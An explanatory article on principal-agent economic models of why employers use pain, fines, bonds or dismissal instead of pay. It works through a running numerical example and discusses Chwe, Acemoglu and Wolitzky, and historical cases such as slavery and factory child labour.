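# Principal-agent models of pain and punishment as incentives

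## The problem of hidden effort

A principal-agent model is a simplified mathematical description of a relationship in which one party, the principal, wants work done and another, the agent, does it. The principal sets rewards and punishments, and the agent then decides how hard to work, which the principal cannot fully observe. Economists apply such models to insurance, sharecropping, executive pay and crime. Most of this research is about money, but a smaller literature is about when a principal will threaten a worker with pain, loss or dismissal instead of offering pay.

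That smaller literature covers a great deal of history. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, point out that for most of human history the threat of force was essential to most labour transactions, from slavery in Greece and Rome to serfdom in Europe and forced labour in the mines of Spanish America. They also cite a 2009 International Labour Organization estimate of more than 12 million forced labourers in the world. Chwe (1990), in *Why Were Workers Whipped?*, observes that one reason to hurt people is to get them to do something, and uses a model to show that threatening pain can be rational, in the sense that it serves the interests of the person making the threat. Calling it rational does not imply approval.

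The models are deliberately crude. Carroll (2021), in *Contract Theory*, describes economic models of this kind as "gross oversimplifications whose purpose is to develop concepts". Economists can use them to identify which circumstances make a principal more or less inclined to use pain, but not to predict how many lashes a given overseer would have ordered.

### Why the principal must go by results

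Laffont and Martimort (2001) argue in *The Theory of Incentives I* that the problem arises when the principal and the agent want different things and the agent also knows something the principal does not. A worker who shared all the principal's aims would need no incentives, and if the principal could see everything a worker did, it would be enough to give an instruction and penalize disobedience.

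When the principal cannot observe effort, rewards and penalties must depend on something else, usually the result of the work. *Moral Hazard* (Rasmusen, 2005) starts with a fixed wage. The worker takes it and makes no effort, so a principal who foresees this offers a wage of zero. The next case assumes that the principal sees output and that output depends only on effort. Hidden effort then causes no problem, because the principal can infer effort from output, pay for the right amount and pay nothing for any other.

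Hidden effort becomes a problem when luck also affects the result. A poor harvest may come from laziness or from drought, so a principal who punishes every poor harvest will punish some people who worked hard.

Even then, some results prove that the agent cheated. Rasmusen's example is a theatre producer who may embezzle the investors' money. An honest production brings in 500 if the show succeeds and loses 100 if it fails. If the producer embezzles, a success brings in only 100 and a failure still loses 100. Revenue of exactly 100 therefore proves theft. The investors can threaten to ruin the producer if revenue is 100 and pay a flat fee otherwise. An honest producer has nothing to fear from this threat, no matter how severe it is. Rasmusen calls this a "boiling-in-oil" contract. Most work produces no such proof, because idle workers sometimes succeed and diligent ones sometimes fail, so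 the principal has to rely on probabilities.

### The two constraints

In the basic model, the principal first states what will follow success and what will follow failure, and the worker accepts or refuses these terms. A worker who accepts then chooses whether to work hard or shirk. The result depends on both this choice and luck, and the principal then pays or punishes the worker according to the result. This assumes that the principal carries out the terms, including any punishment.

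The same example applies to all the models that follow. Working hard costs the worker 1, in the same units as pay and pain, and raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9. Both parties are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about averages, so a 50% chance of 2 is worth the same to them as a certain 1. The example adds numbers to Laffont and Martimort's model, which has two levels of effort and two possible results. Rasmusen's *Further Topics in Moral Hazard* (2005) uses the same probabilities for a corporate executive whose effort costs 10.

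The worker's payoff is *s* after a success and *f* after a failure. Each payoff is pay minus pain, before subtracting the cost of effort, *c*. The chance of success is *p₁* with hard work and *p₀* without it.

The incentive constraint is the condition that working hard leaves the worker at least as well off as shirking:

*p₁s* + (1 − *p₁*)*f* − *c* ≥ *p₀s* + (1 − *p₀*)*f*

Collecting terms gives a shorter version:

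(*p₁* − *p₀*)(*s* − *f*) ≥ *c*

In the example, hard work raises the worker's chance of receiving *s* instead of *f* by 0.4. For that to be worth an effort of 1, 0.4 × (*s* − *f*) must be at least 1, so *s* must exceed *f* by at least 2.5. The required gap grows quickly as effort has less effect on the chance of success. If hard work raised that chance only from 0.5 to 0.6, the gap would have to be at least 10.

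The condition depends only on the difference between *s* and *f*, which the principal can create with pay, pain or both. Rasmusen writes that an incentive contract aims to make the agent better off taking the right action than the wrong one, and that either a carrot or a stick will do that. Acemoglu and Wolitzky, who let effort vary continuously, get a condition of the same form, in which the payoff after success, net of any punishment, must exceed the net payoff after failure by the cost of a little extra effort. They add that a principal would never both pay and punish after the same result, since the pain would cancel the pay and waste the money.

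The participation constraint is the condition that accepting the terms leaves the worker at least as well off as refusing them. Write *u* for the outside option, which is what the worker gets by refusing or leaving:

*p₁s* + (1 − *p₁*)*f* − *c* ≥ *u*

If the principal sets the gap at exactly 2.5, this reduces to *f* + 1.25 ≥ *u*, so the level of the payoffs does matter here. The table shows three ways of producing the same gap.

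| Scheme | Payoff after success | Payoff after failure | Average payoff from working hard, net of effort | Average payoff from shirking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay only | 2.5 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Pay and loss | 1.25 | −1.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Pain only | 0 | −2.5 | −1.25 | −1.25 |

In each row the worker is indifferent between working and shirking, and economists conventionally assume that an indifferent worker works. The three schemes are therefore equally strong as incentives, but they are very different as offers. A worker whose outside option is worth 0 will accept either scheme that includes pay and refuse the one that uses only pain. A worker whose outside option is worth −1.25 or less will accept all three.

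In some of these models, "accept" implies more choice than the worker has. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, a worker rejects the terms by running away, and the participation constraint is the condition that running away leaves the worker no better off than staying.

### The zero point and the kinds of penalty

A bonus of 2.5 for success and a beating for failure that lowers the worker's utility by 2.5 have the same effect in the incentive constraint. Punishment therefore has to be defined relative to a zero point, which here is no pay and no pain, again before subtracting the disutility of effort.

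*Costly Rewards and Punishments* (Xu Lee, 2019) uses the same benchmark for a practical reason. Moving the agent away from zero in either direction costs the principal something, so the least costly option is to leave the agent there, like a teacher who gives neither praise nor reprimands. "Punishment is not simply a lack of a reward," Xu Lee writes. Expectations can shift the benchmark, however. Xu Lee observes that sharing an office is no punishment for people who expected bad conditions, while people who expected good ones may feel punished when the free smoothies stop. In what follows, zero stays fixed, even for a worker who expected a bonus.

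The outside option is a separate quantity. It may be above zero for someone with a decent job waiting elsewhere, or far below zero for someone who would otherwise starve.

With zero fixed, we can distinguish three penalties a principal might use. Withholding a reward takes the worker from 2.5 down to 0 but no lower, and the principal keeps the money. A fine takes the worker below zero, and the principal gains what the worker loses. The worker's wealth limits how large the fine can be. A punishment, in the sense used from here on, also takes the worker below zero but transfers no money to the principal. Whipping is the clearest example.

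*The Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1984) shows that a sensible authority would take all of an offender's money before adding any prison time. In its model of law enforcement, a fine only moves money from one person to another, while each month in prison harms the prisoner and costs the public money. If an offender facing both punishments would still have money left, the authority can shorten the sentence slightly and raise the fine by just enough to keep the deterrent the same. This avoids the harm and expense of the extra prison time. The paper assumes a government that weighs everyone's welfare, but the argument is stronger for a selfish principal, who keeps the fine.

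Rasmusen gives an example from colonial India of what happens when people cannot pay for the harm they cause. A draft of the Indian Penal Code by Macaulay, the British politician and historian, made it a crime to break a contract to carry passengers. The men who carried palanquins, or covered litters, sometimes abandoned their passengers in desolate country, and they were too poor to pay damages.

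Dismissal sends the worker back to the outside option, without inflicting pain or collecting money. Its force depends on how much better the job is than that alternative. Rasmusen notes that firing has no effect if the worker can immediately find an equally good job. Dismissal can also impose a replacement cost on the principal, who has to fill the position.

### First-best effort

Economists measure the damage from hidden effort against first-best effort, which is the effort the parties would agree on if effort were observable and money could move freely in both directions. Suppose a success is worth 10 to the principal and a failure nothing. Hard work succeeds 90% of the time, so it yields 9 on average. The effort is as bad for the worker as losing 1, which leaves 8 to divide. Shirking succeeds 50% of the time and yields 5. First-best effort is therefore hard work, and it remains so as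 long as a success is worth at least 2.5, because at that value the extra 0.4 chance of success is worth 1, just enough to make up for the effort.

If the principal could see effort and the worker's outside option were worth 0, the principal could get hard work simply by paying 1 for it and nothing for anything less.

Hidden effort alone changes neither how hard the worker works nor what the principal pays on average. Suppose the principal pays 1.25 after a success and collects a fine of 1.25 after a failure. The gap of 2.5 is enough to make the worker work hard. The average payment is 0.9 × 1.25 − 0.1 × 1.25 = 1, the same as if the principal could observe effort. Laffont and Martimort prove that, in general, when the agent is risk-neutral and fines are unlimited, the principal gets first-best effort at first-best cost.

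What Carroll calls "selling the firm to the agent" achieves the same result. The worker pays the principal 8 in advance and keeps whatever the work produces. Success now earns the worker the full 10 more than failure, so the worker has every reason to work hard, and the average payoff after the purchase price and the effort is 0. Rasmusen's executive, whose success is worth 400 to the company and whose outside option is worth 5, could in principle have a contract of this type, with a wage of 55 after a success and −345 after a failure. This contract satisfies both constraints, but it requires the company to collect 345 from an executive who may not have it.

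A theory of punishment therefore needs both hidden effort and something that limits the use of money as an incentive. One candidate is risk aversion, because a worker who dislikes uncertainty will demand extra pay for bearing it. Another is poverty, which is more important for the study of coercion.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that in their model, an employer who could dictate effort or impose large enough fines would get first-best effort, and the amount of force used would no longer depend on the worker's alternatives or the price of the product. They also note that under perfect monitoring, no punishment would ever take place in models like theirs, because the threat would be enough to keep workers from giving cause for it. They take the frequency of real punishments in coercive workplaces as a sign that hidden effort is central to coercion. The inference is reasonable, but it assumes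 that masters beat people to get work out of them, and beatings done out of cruelty would have left many of the same scars.

### What separates the models

All the models of pain and punishment have the gap of 2.5, or a similar one, but they differ in what the principal can use to close it.

The principal can impose the fine of 1.25 only on a worker who has at least 1.25 to lose. If the worker has nothing, the principal must either pay the whole 2.5 after a success, which can give the worker more than was needed to get them to accept, or use pain instead.

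The worker's alternatives limit how bad the terms can be. Chwe finds that pain falls on people with bad alternatives. His model takes those alternatives as given, while Acemoglu and Wolitzky let the principal make them worse.

Punishing is also a burden on the principal. In the example, a diligent worker still fails one time in ten, so a principal who relies on threats will have to carry some of them out, and someone must be available to do it. The principal may prefer to dismiss the worker instead. Whether dismissal is a serious threat depends on how good the job is and how much it costs to replace the worker.

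## Limited liability: workers who own nothing

In the running example, the principal can get hard work for an average payment of 1 when fines are available. If the worker owns nothing and the principal can't use pain, the harshest punishment for failure is to pay nothing, so the whole gap of 2.5 has to come from pay after a success.

A diligent worker succeeds nine times in ten, so the average payment is 2.25. Subtracting the effort leaves the worker with 1.25, although someone with an outside option of 0 would have accepted 0. The extra 1.25 is a rent, the amount by which the worker's expected payoff exceeds the outside option. Economists call it a limited-liability rent because there is a limit, here zero, on how much money anyone can take from the worker.

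The rent depends on what a shirker could earn. A shirker succeeds by luck half the time and is paid 2.5 for each success, so shirking earns 1.25 on average. The principal cannot tell a lucky shirker from a diligent worker, so a diligent worker must earn at least as much after subtracting the cost of effort. When the outside option is 0, the rent is *p₀c*/(*p₁* − *p₀*). If shirkers never succeeded, even a worker who owns nothing would get no rent. If hard work raised the chance of success only from 0.5 to 0.6, the rent would be 5, five times the cost of effort.

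A better outside option reduces the rent one for one. A worker who could get 1.25 elsewhere earns no rent, so limited liability costs the principal nothing. A worker whose alternative is worth −2 earns a rent of 3.25 from the same pay, because a principal who can use only money cannot profit from the worker's desperation.

The same thing happens to the executive in Rasmusen's Lucky Executive game. The corporation cannot pay a negative wage, so it cannot use the contract with a fine of 345. Instead, it pays 25 when profit is high and nothing when it is low. After subtracting 10 for effort, the executive gets 12.5 on average, a rent of 7.5 over the outside option of 5. The corporation makes 337.5 on average. It would have made 345 if it could observe effort, so the rent comes entirely out of its profit. It still makes far more than the 195 it would make by paying a flat 5 and accepting low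 effort.

Rasmusen suggests this may be a reason to hire rich people rather than poor ones. The executive would not need to be very rich, because a wage of 17.5 after high profit and a fine of 7.5 after low profit would satisfy both constraints and eliminate the rent.

### Why effort falls below first best

So far the rent only moves money from the principal to the worker. But the principal treats it as a cost of getting hard work, and sometimes decides the work is not worth it.

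Suppose a success is worth 5 instead of 10. Hard work raises average output by 2 and costs the worker 1, so it is still the first-best effort. But the principal would have to pay a penniless worker 2.25 to gain that 2, and does better by paying nothing and letting the worker shirk. The principal wants hard work only if a success is worth at least 5.625, while the first-best threshold is 2.5. Between those two values, the worker shirks even though hard work would produce more than it costs.

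Sappington (1983), in *Limited liability contracts between principal and agent*, analyses this trade-off when the principal can choose how much output to ask for, not just whether the agent works. Both parties are risk-neutral, and neither knows when they sign how favourable conditions will be. Only the agent learns this before deciding how much to produce. The principal sees only the output and cannot pay the agent less than a set minimum. Without that minimum, the principal could sell the firm to the agent and get the efficient output in all conditions. Because of it, the principal chooses to ask for less than the efficient output, except in the best conditions and in those so bad that producing nothing is efficient.

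The discussion-paper version, Sappington's *Limited Liability Contracts*, has an example with two equally likely states, which can be thought of as bad and good years. Producing *x* costs the agent *x*² in a bad year and *x*²/4 in a good one. The efficient outputs are 1/2 in a bad year and 2 in a good year. To get 1/2 in a bad year, the principal must pay at least 1/4, the cost of producing it. But in a good year the agent could also produce 1/2, at a cost of 1/16, and keep the remaining 3/16. To get 2 in a good year, the principal therefore has to pay the production cost of 1 plus 3/16, or 19/16.

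The principal can reduce that extra payment by asking for less in bad years. The best bad-year target is 2/7. This reduces output, but an agent who pretends that a good year is bad now gains only 3/49, so the good-year payment falls to 52/49. The principal's average profit rises from about 0.53 to 0.57, compared with 0.625 without the floor. The more likely good years are, the lower the principal sets the bad-year target. If the agent can bear larger losses, the contract moves towards first best and eventually reaches it.

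Innes (1990), in *Limited Liability and Incentive Contracting with Ex-ante Action Choices*, studied a person with a project and no money to fund it. In the model, as Georgiadis describes it in *Debt Contracts & Credit Rationing*, a risk-neutral entrepreneur offers terms to a risk-neutral investor, who must get the investment back on average. The entrepreneur then chooses how hard to work. Profit also depends on luck, but higher profits are stronger evidence of hard work. The repayment cannot exceed the profit.

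Under these assumptions, the best contract gives the investor the entire profit if it is below some threshold and nothing if it is above. This concentrates the entrepreneur's reward on the results that hard work makes most likely. But an entrepreneur just short of the threshold could secretly borrow enough to get over it, and an investor who expected a very high profit would want to sabotage the project. Innes therefore adds the condition that the repayment never falls as profit rises. The best contract is then ordinary debt, in which the investor takes all the profit up to a fixed amount and the entrepreneur keeps the rest.

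Debt leaves the entrepreneur with too little reason to work. In a version with two results, suppose the project costs 4, returns 10 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, and succeeds 90% of the time with hard work. A failed entrepreneur cannot repay, so the investor needs about 4.44 from each success to break even. The entrepreneur bears the whole cost of effort but keeps only 5.56 of the 10 that a success adds. An entrepreneur who can vary effort by small amounts will therefore choose less than the first-best level.

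Some people cannot borrow at all. If the project costs 7.5, it is still worth doing, since it yields 9 on average and the effort costs 1. But an investor who puts up the whole amount needs 8.33 after a success. That leaves the entrepreneur 1.67, which is less than the 2.5 needed to make hard work worthwhile, so no lender will agree. By Georgiadis's formula, the entrepreneur must put in at least 0.75 of their own money to get a loan. A poor worker who wanted to leave a bad employer and become self-employed could face the same problem.

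### What the assumption leaves open

In company law, limited liability is a protection. Sappington mentions bankruptcy clauses and the rule that shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares. In the study of coercion, it means that the worker has no wealth to take. Acemoglu and Wolitzky therefore require wages to be zero or more, but they warn readers that this does not give the worker any legal protection, and the principal in their model is free to hurt the worker.

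A floor on payments is different from a floor on the agent's payoff. Sappington uses a floor on payments and notes that the limit could instead apply to the agent's final utility, which would rule out pain as well as fines. Xu Lee defines limited liability to mean that the principal cannot lower the agent's payoff while benefiting directly from doing so, which still allows pain that brings the principal no direct benefit.

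Limited liability rules out fines and makes rewards expensive, so a punishment that needs no money becomes more valuable by comparison. Suppose the principal threatens to inflict pain worth 1 after each failure. If the worker has enough money to pay fines, the principal has already pushed the worker down to the outside option, so the threat lowers the worker's average payoff by 0.1 and the principal has to make that up in pay. If the worker has nothing, the same threat lets the principal cut the payment for success from 2.5 to 1.5, which saves 0.9 on average. The worker still accepts the job and keeps a rent of 0.25. An overseer and a whip cost the same in both cases. Chwe's model starts from this substitution of pain for fines.

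### Bonds as an alternative to pain

A bond is a sum that the worker deposits in advance and the principal keeps after a failure. Suppose the worker can deposit 1. After a success the principal pays the worker 2.5, including the returned deposit. The worker's rent is 0.25, the same as under the threat of pain, but the principal's average cost is 1.25 instead of 1.35. The cost is 0.1 lower because the principal keeps a forfeited deposit, while pain benefits nobody.

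In general, a bond of *W* reduces the rent to 1.25 − *W*. The last column of the table shows how valuable a success must be for the principal to want hard work.

| Bond | Payoff after success | Payoff after failure | Principal's average cost | Worker's rent | Value of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.25 | 1.25 | 5.625 |
| 0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 4.375 |
| 1 | 1.5 | −1 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 3.125 |
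| 1.25 | 1.25 | −1.25 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 |

With a bond of 1.25, the worker earns no rent and effort returns to its first-best level. A larger bond would not save the principal any money, because the worker would demand higher pay.

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, applied this idea to police and other officials who might take bribes. In their model, as restated in Olken's *Corruption Lecture*, an official caught taking a bribe loses the job and earns the ordinary outside wage. To keep the official honest, the job must pay a premium over that wage equal to the bribe multiplied by the chance of escaping detection and divided by the chance of detection. For a bribe of 100 and a 20% chance of detection, the premium is 400. This is a large rent for merely refraining from crime, so Becker and Stigler suggest selling the job for 400, which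 leaves the official with only the market wage overall but still with 400 to lose.

### Workers who cannot pay

One objection to deposits is that the people whom a principal might otherwise whip have no money to post one. Rasmusen says that bonds are impractical if workers are poor. Bonds are used where contractors have money, as on BART, the San Francisco subway, where contractors had to post a performance bond for the full value of the work. Surety companies generally guarantee five to 20 times a contractor's net worth, so a worker who owns nothing could not get a guarantee on those terms.

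A borrowed bond gives a poor worker too little incentive to work hard, for the same reason that Georgiadis's entrepreneur cannot get a loan. Suppose a lender puts up the bond of 1.25. If the worker fails, the bond is lost and the worker cannot repay, so the lender needs about 1.39 back after each success. The worker then keeps 1.11 of the 2.5 after a success and gets nothing after a failure. Hard work requires a gap of 2.5 between the two, so the worker will shirk, and a lender who foresees this will refuse the loan.

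A better reply is that workers can build up a bond on the job by accepting low pay early on in return for high pay or a pension later. Holding back wages until a job is finished has a similar effect. Under an old rule, sailors got no wages if their ship was wrecked. Rasmusen cites the jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes's conjecture that the rule was meant to stop them from taking to the lifeboats too soon.

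Akerlof and Katz (1989), in *Workers' Trust Funds and the Logic of Wage Profiles*, show that deferred pay is not a perfect substitute for a deposit. They treat the withheld wages as a trust fund, which the worker loses if the firm catches them shirking. The fund deters shirking only once it is at least as large as the gain from shirking divided by the rate of detection. If shirking is worth 10 a month and the firm catches a shirker at a rate of 5% a month, the fund must be at least 200. A worker who deposits 200 on the first day never shirks. If the firm instead withholds the full 50 a month that a worker could earn elsewhere, the fund takes four months to reach 200, and the worker gains by shirking until then. A worker with no savings would also need money to live on during those four months.

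To prevent shirking from the first day, the firm has to promise the worker 200 more than the worker could have earned elsewhere over a whole career. The cheapest way to do this is to pay everything at retirement. The worker still gets a rent, like the penniless worker in the running example.

Akerlof and Katz describe cases in which the firm can avoid paying this premium. It can start recruits in jobs that are easy to watch and move them to less supervised work once the fund is large enough. If new workers produce little anyway, the firm may prefer to let them shirk for a while. A worker who would struggle to find another job after a dismissal, or would have to pay a lot to move, already has something to lose. Workers don't need money for any of this, but most of it depends on a long relationship and an employer who keeps promises.

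Employers spend a great deal on supervision, and direct bonds are "very rare although not unknown", according to *Are Efficiency Wages Efficient?* by Dickens, Katz and Lang. The paper points out that this is odd if bonds have no limit. In Akerlof and Katz's formula, a firm that halves its rate of detection can keep the same deterrent by doubling the bond. Since supervision costs money and demanding a larger bond costs nothing, firms would then spend almost nothing on watching workers and demand enormous bonds.

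Shirking is also expensive enough to be worth preventing. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* cites the Peach Bottom nuclear power plant, which closed in the late 1980s because its managers could not stop widespread sleeping in the control room. Replacement power cost the owners about $14 million a month. Dickens and colleagues infer that something must limit the size of bonds. That seems right, but their argument does not show what the limit is. Workers' poverty is only one possibility.

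### Employers who keep the bond

Another candidate is the employer's dishonesty. Akerlof and Katz assume that firms never dismiss a worker on a false charge. Suppose the worker succeeds and only the principal knows. By reporting a failure, the principal saves 2.5, whether or not there is a bond. The cheated worker has worked for nothing, and one who posted a bond also loses the 1.25 deposit. Bonds also make a cruder fraud possible, since someone with no real work to offer could collect deposits and then declare that everyone had failed.

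The usual reply is that cheating ruins an employer's reputation. Akerlof and Katz discuss a 1986 paper by Hutchens, who found that workers' fear of being cheated out of delayed pay acts as a fixed cost of each new hire. Firms with a reputation for honesty avoid this cost, while firms whose workers fear cheating prefer to hire young people, because they can spread the cost over a longer career. Reputation protects coerced workers less, since they may know that a master cheats and still be unable to refuse to work for him.

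A neutral third party could also hold the money. Suppose the principal pays a flat wage of 1.25, and the worker deposits 2.5 with an outsider, who returns it after a success and keeps it after a failure. The worker's payoffs are 1.25 and −1.25, as before, but the principal no longer gains by lying. The principal's average cost rises from 1 to 1.25, which is still far below 2.25. But the deposit is twice as large, so even fewer workers can afford it.

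A threat of pain can produce the same payoffs without a deposit. The principal pays the flat wage of 1.25 and inflicts pain worth 2.5 after each failure. Even a destitute worker can suffer pain, and the principal makes no money by inflicting it on someone who has succeeded. So the two main objections to bonds, that workers are poor and that employers are dishonest, are reasons for a principal to prefer pain.

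## Chwe's model: pain as part of a contract

In Chwe's model, a principal can pay a penniless worker wages and also inflict pain on them. As Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe the model, the worker can refuse the contract and take a fixed outside option, so the principal can beat the worker only under a contract that is, overall, no worse for the worker than the outside option.

To see how this works in the running example, suppose that inflicting pain costs the principal nothing. The principal wants hard work for the lowest average pay. Paying after a failure or hurting the worker after a success would narrow the gap of 2.5 that makes hard work worthwhile, so the principal only has to choose the pay after a success, *w*, and the pain after a failure, *z*. With an outside option of *u*, the two constraints are:

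*w* + *z* ≥ 2.5

0.9*w* − 0.1*z* − 1 ≥ *u*

Each extra unit of pain lets the principal cut the pay for success by one unit without weakening the incentive. The principal therefore keeps replacing pay with pain until the worker is on the point of refusing. Both constraints then hold exactly, and solving them gives:

*z* = 1.25 − *u* and *w* = 1.25 + *u*

These formulas apply when the outside option is between −1.25 and 1.25. If it is 0, the worker gets 1.25 after a success and suffers pain worth 1.25 after a failure. Average pay is 1.125, half the 2.25 the principal would need to pay without pain. The worker's rent falls from 1.25 to 0. The principal gains 1.125 of that through lower wages. The other 0.125 is the worker's average suffering, given that one attempt in ten fails, and it benefits nobody.

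| Outside option | Pay after success | Pain after failure | Average pay | Worker's rent if pain were impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.25 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| −0.5 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 0.675 | 1.75 |
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.125 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.575 | 0.75 |
| 1.25 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.25 | 0 |

The pain after a failure always equals the rent that the worker would have earned if pain were impossible. Cutting the pay for success by one unit and adding one unit of pain for failure makes the worker one unit worse off in either case, so removing the rent takes an equal amount of pain. In general, the pain is *p₀c*/(*p₁* − *p₀*) − *u*.

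A worker whose outside option is above 1.25 receives no rent, so a principal who threatened them with pain would have to compensate them for it and would save nothing. When the outside option is below −1.25, pay is already zero and a threat of 2.5 is enough to get hard work, so the principal gains nothing from threatening more. A worker whose outside option is −3 has an average payoff of −1.25 under this threat, which counts as a rent of 1.75 even though the worker is paid nothing and is sometimes beaten.

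### Why bad alternatives lead to pain

Chwe's main result is that principals inflict pain on people who are "poor in the sense of having bad alternatives". As Beber and Blattman (2010) summarize it in *The Industrial Organization of Rebellion*, the best contract uses money rather than pain once the worker's outside option is good enough.

Lacking a good alternative job is different from lacking wealth, and in the example a principal uses pain only on workers who lack both. A penniless worker with a good job waiting elsewhere would leave if threatened. If a worker had savings but no good alternative, the principal would use fines instead, because the principal can keep the money.

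Xu Lee notes that economists can set the outside option to zero without affecting the analysis when all incentives are transfers of money, but that the outside option becomes important once the principal can use costly non-monetary punishments. Xu Lee applies this to Wittman's 1984 question of why markets mostly use rewards while governments mostly use coercion. Wittman answered that punishment is cheaper to administer for someone with coercive power. Xu Lee suggests that people dealing with a coercive government may have worse alternatives than people dealing with an employer.

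A captive's outside option is to try to escape. Beber and Blattman, who study rebel groups that abduct recruits, calculate its value from the chance of getting away, the value of life outside and the punishment for being caught. In their illustration, a successful escape is worth 0.25 and a failed one −1. The outside option is worth −0.625 to a recruit with a 30% chance of escaping and 0.125 to one with a 90% chance. Its value is positive only if the chance of escape is above 80%. In their model, the leader rewards the recruits who are most able to escape, because they would run away if threatened.

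The treatment a recruit will put up with depends on how good the recruit thinks the alternatives are. Beber and Blattman point out that rebel groups routinely restrict information and spread falsehoods. A recruit who wrongly believes that life outside is terrible will put up with the same treatment as someone for whom it really is terrible.

The mix of pay and pain also depends on how closely results depend on effort. Suppose hard work raises the chance of success only from 0.5 to 0.6. The gap must now be 10 instead of 2.5. For a worker whose outside option is −1.25, the best contract pays 3.75 after a success and inflicts pain worth 6.25 after a failure. The same worker got no pay in the original example. Diligent workers now fail 40% of the time, so a principal who relied only on pain would hurt them so often that they would refuse or run away.

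This fits some of the evidence on slavery. Dari-Mattiacci (2013), in *Slavery and Information*, finds that in both Rome and the Atlantic world, slaves whose work was hard for masters to assess were more likely to be freed. Masters used freedom to reward good performance. Fenoaltea (1984), in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, explains differences between jobs another way. In his model, the advantages and disadvantages of supervision and pain, compared with ordinary rewards, depend on whether a job mainly requires effort or care. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite him for the view that coercion is relatively rare in work that requires care.

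### Risk-averse workers

So far the worker has cared only about averages. *Violence in Incentives*, the discussion-paper version of Chwe's article, cites Grossman and Hart's 1983 analysis of the principal-agent problem, a standard treatment of workers who dislike risk. Large bonuses are an expensive way to motivate such workers, because each extra unit of money is worth less to them than the one before.

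Suppose the worker's payoff from money is its square root, so that 4 units of money are worth only twice as much as 1. Pain and effort count as before. Without pain, the worker needs a payoff of 2.5 after a success, so the principal must pay 6.25, or 5.625 on average. If the outside option is 0 and the principal can use pain, the worker needs a payoff of only 1.25 after a success, so the principal pays about 1.56, or 1.41 on average. Using pain now saves the principal three-quarters of the wage bill instead of half.

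The worker's disutility from pain is still 1.25, because the two constraints depend on the worker's payoffs and not on what those payoffs cost the principal. Pain also still disappears at an outside option of 1.25. Risk aversion therefore raises the profit from using pain, but the principal would use pain even on a risk-neutral worker.

Risk aversion can also lead the principal to pay workers with good alternatives something even when they fail. If the outside option is 2.25, the cheapest contract gives a risk-averse worker a payoff of 3.5 after a success and 1 after a failure. A contract that paid only for success would require a larger bonus and cost more on average.

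### When pain increases total output

The outside option also determines whether pain leads to more or less waste. If a success is worth 5 and the outside option is 0, a principal who can use only money earns more by letting the worker shirk. With pain, hard work costs the principal only 1.125, which is less than the 2 it adds to average output. The principal's profit rises from 2.5 to 3.375, and the worker's average payoff is 0 either way.

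According to Acemoglu and Wolitzky, coercion typically makes the relationship more efficient in Chwe's model but always reduces total welfare in their own. In the case above, hidden effort and limited liability had prevented worthwhile work, and the threat of pain increases efficiency by making that work profitable for the principal.

But if a success is worth 10, the principal would have paid for hard work even without the threat of pain. The threat then adds nothing to output. It transfers 1.125 from the worker to the principal and causes 0.125 of suffering on average.

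Pain can also make people work too hard. A worker whose outside option is −1.25 will work hard for no pay under a threat of 2.5. Because the principal pays nothing, he will demand hard work even if a success is worth only 0.1 and the extra effort raises average output by just 0.04. The worker loses 1 from the effort and an average of 0.25 from pain. In the example, a principal who can inflict pain demands more than first-best effort from some workers once their outside option falls below about −0.14. Whether pain is "typically" efficient therefore depends on how bad the typical worker's outside option is.

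### Earlier models of slavery

Economists had modelled slavery before Chwe. Findlay's *Slavery, Incentives, and Manumission* and Canarella and Tomaske's *The Optimal Utilization of Slaves*, both from 1975, treat slaves as what Acemoglu and Wolitzky call "machines", which turn the owner's payments and force into output. In *An Economic Analysis of Slavery* (1977), Barzel compared slavery with free labour. He assumed that only slaves need monitoring and that they work harder than free workers.

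Chwe writes that his model corrects a confusion in earlier models of slavery, which may well be between threatening pain and inflicting it. If force is an input like fuel, more force produces more output. In a model with hidden effort, the threat produces the output, and the principal inflicts pain only when the work fails. With an outside option of 0, a diligent worker suffers average pain of 0.125, while a shirker under the same contract suffers 0.625. An owner who compared the two might conclude that whipping makes people less productive, even though a credible threat could still get more work from people who had no reason to work before.

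Chwe's model separates forcing people to stay from getting them to work. Chwe says that one person forces another to be her labourer by "(even indirectly) changing her reservation utility", or outside option. A guard at the gate does this by making it harder to leave, whereas an overseer with a whip makes failure worse than success. A principal could employ the guard without the overseer, and a worker who is free to leave might still accept a job with an overseer. Barzel overlooks this distinction by assuming that slaves work harder, which makes effort depend directly on whether someone is a slave. In Chwe's model, effort depends on the contract, and slavery matters because it affects which contracts a person will accept.

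### Factory children

Chwe also uses the model to explain why employers beat child workers but not adults during the Industrial Revolution. Before then, most European industrial workers had controlled their own pace and hours, according to UC Davis' *Factory Discipline* (1999). Factory owners took that control away, so they needed a way to enforce the new rules.

According to Beber and Blattman, Chwe's model explains why employers beat children rather than adults by children's poor outside options. In the running example, an adult whose alternative is worth 1.25 gets 2.5 for a success and no pain for a failure. A child who does the same job equally well, but whose alternative is worth 0, gets 1.25 for a success and a beating for a failure. An employer who offered the adult the child's terms would lose the adult to another job.

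This explains how an employer would treat a child, but not why the employer would hire one. In Beber and Blattman's basic model, where rewards and punishments take equal resources, a rebel leader always prefers adults, who are more able, and rewards them. Children are better recruits only under further assumptions, such as that punishment takes few resources.

Parents' control over their children's work could also explain these facts. The model has a single worker who receives the pay, suffers the pain and decides whether to accept the job. In a factory family, a parent might make the decision and take the wages while the child did the work. If the child kept none of the money, a bonus would give the child no direct reason to work hard, and the employer would have to threaten pain worth the full 2.5. The parent would accept as long as the wage was high enough to outweigh any concern for the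 child. Employers would then beat children even if the children had good alternatives, because the parents made the choice.

If Chwe is right, better alternatives for children should have reduced beatings. If instead the problem was that parents collected the wages, employers could have reduced beatings by rewarding the children directly.

### Did beaten children earn more?

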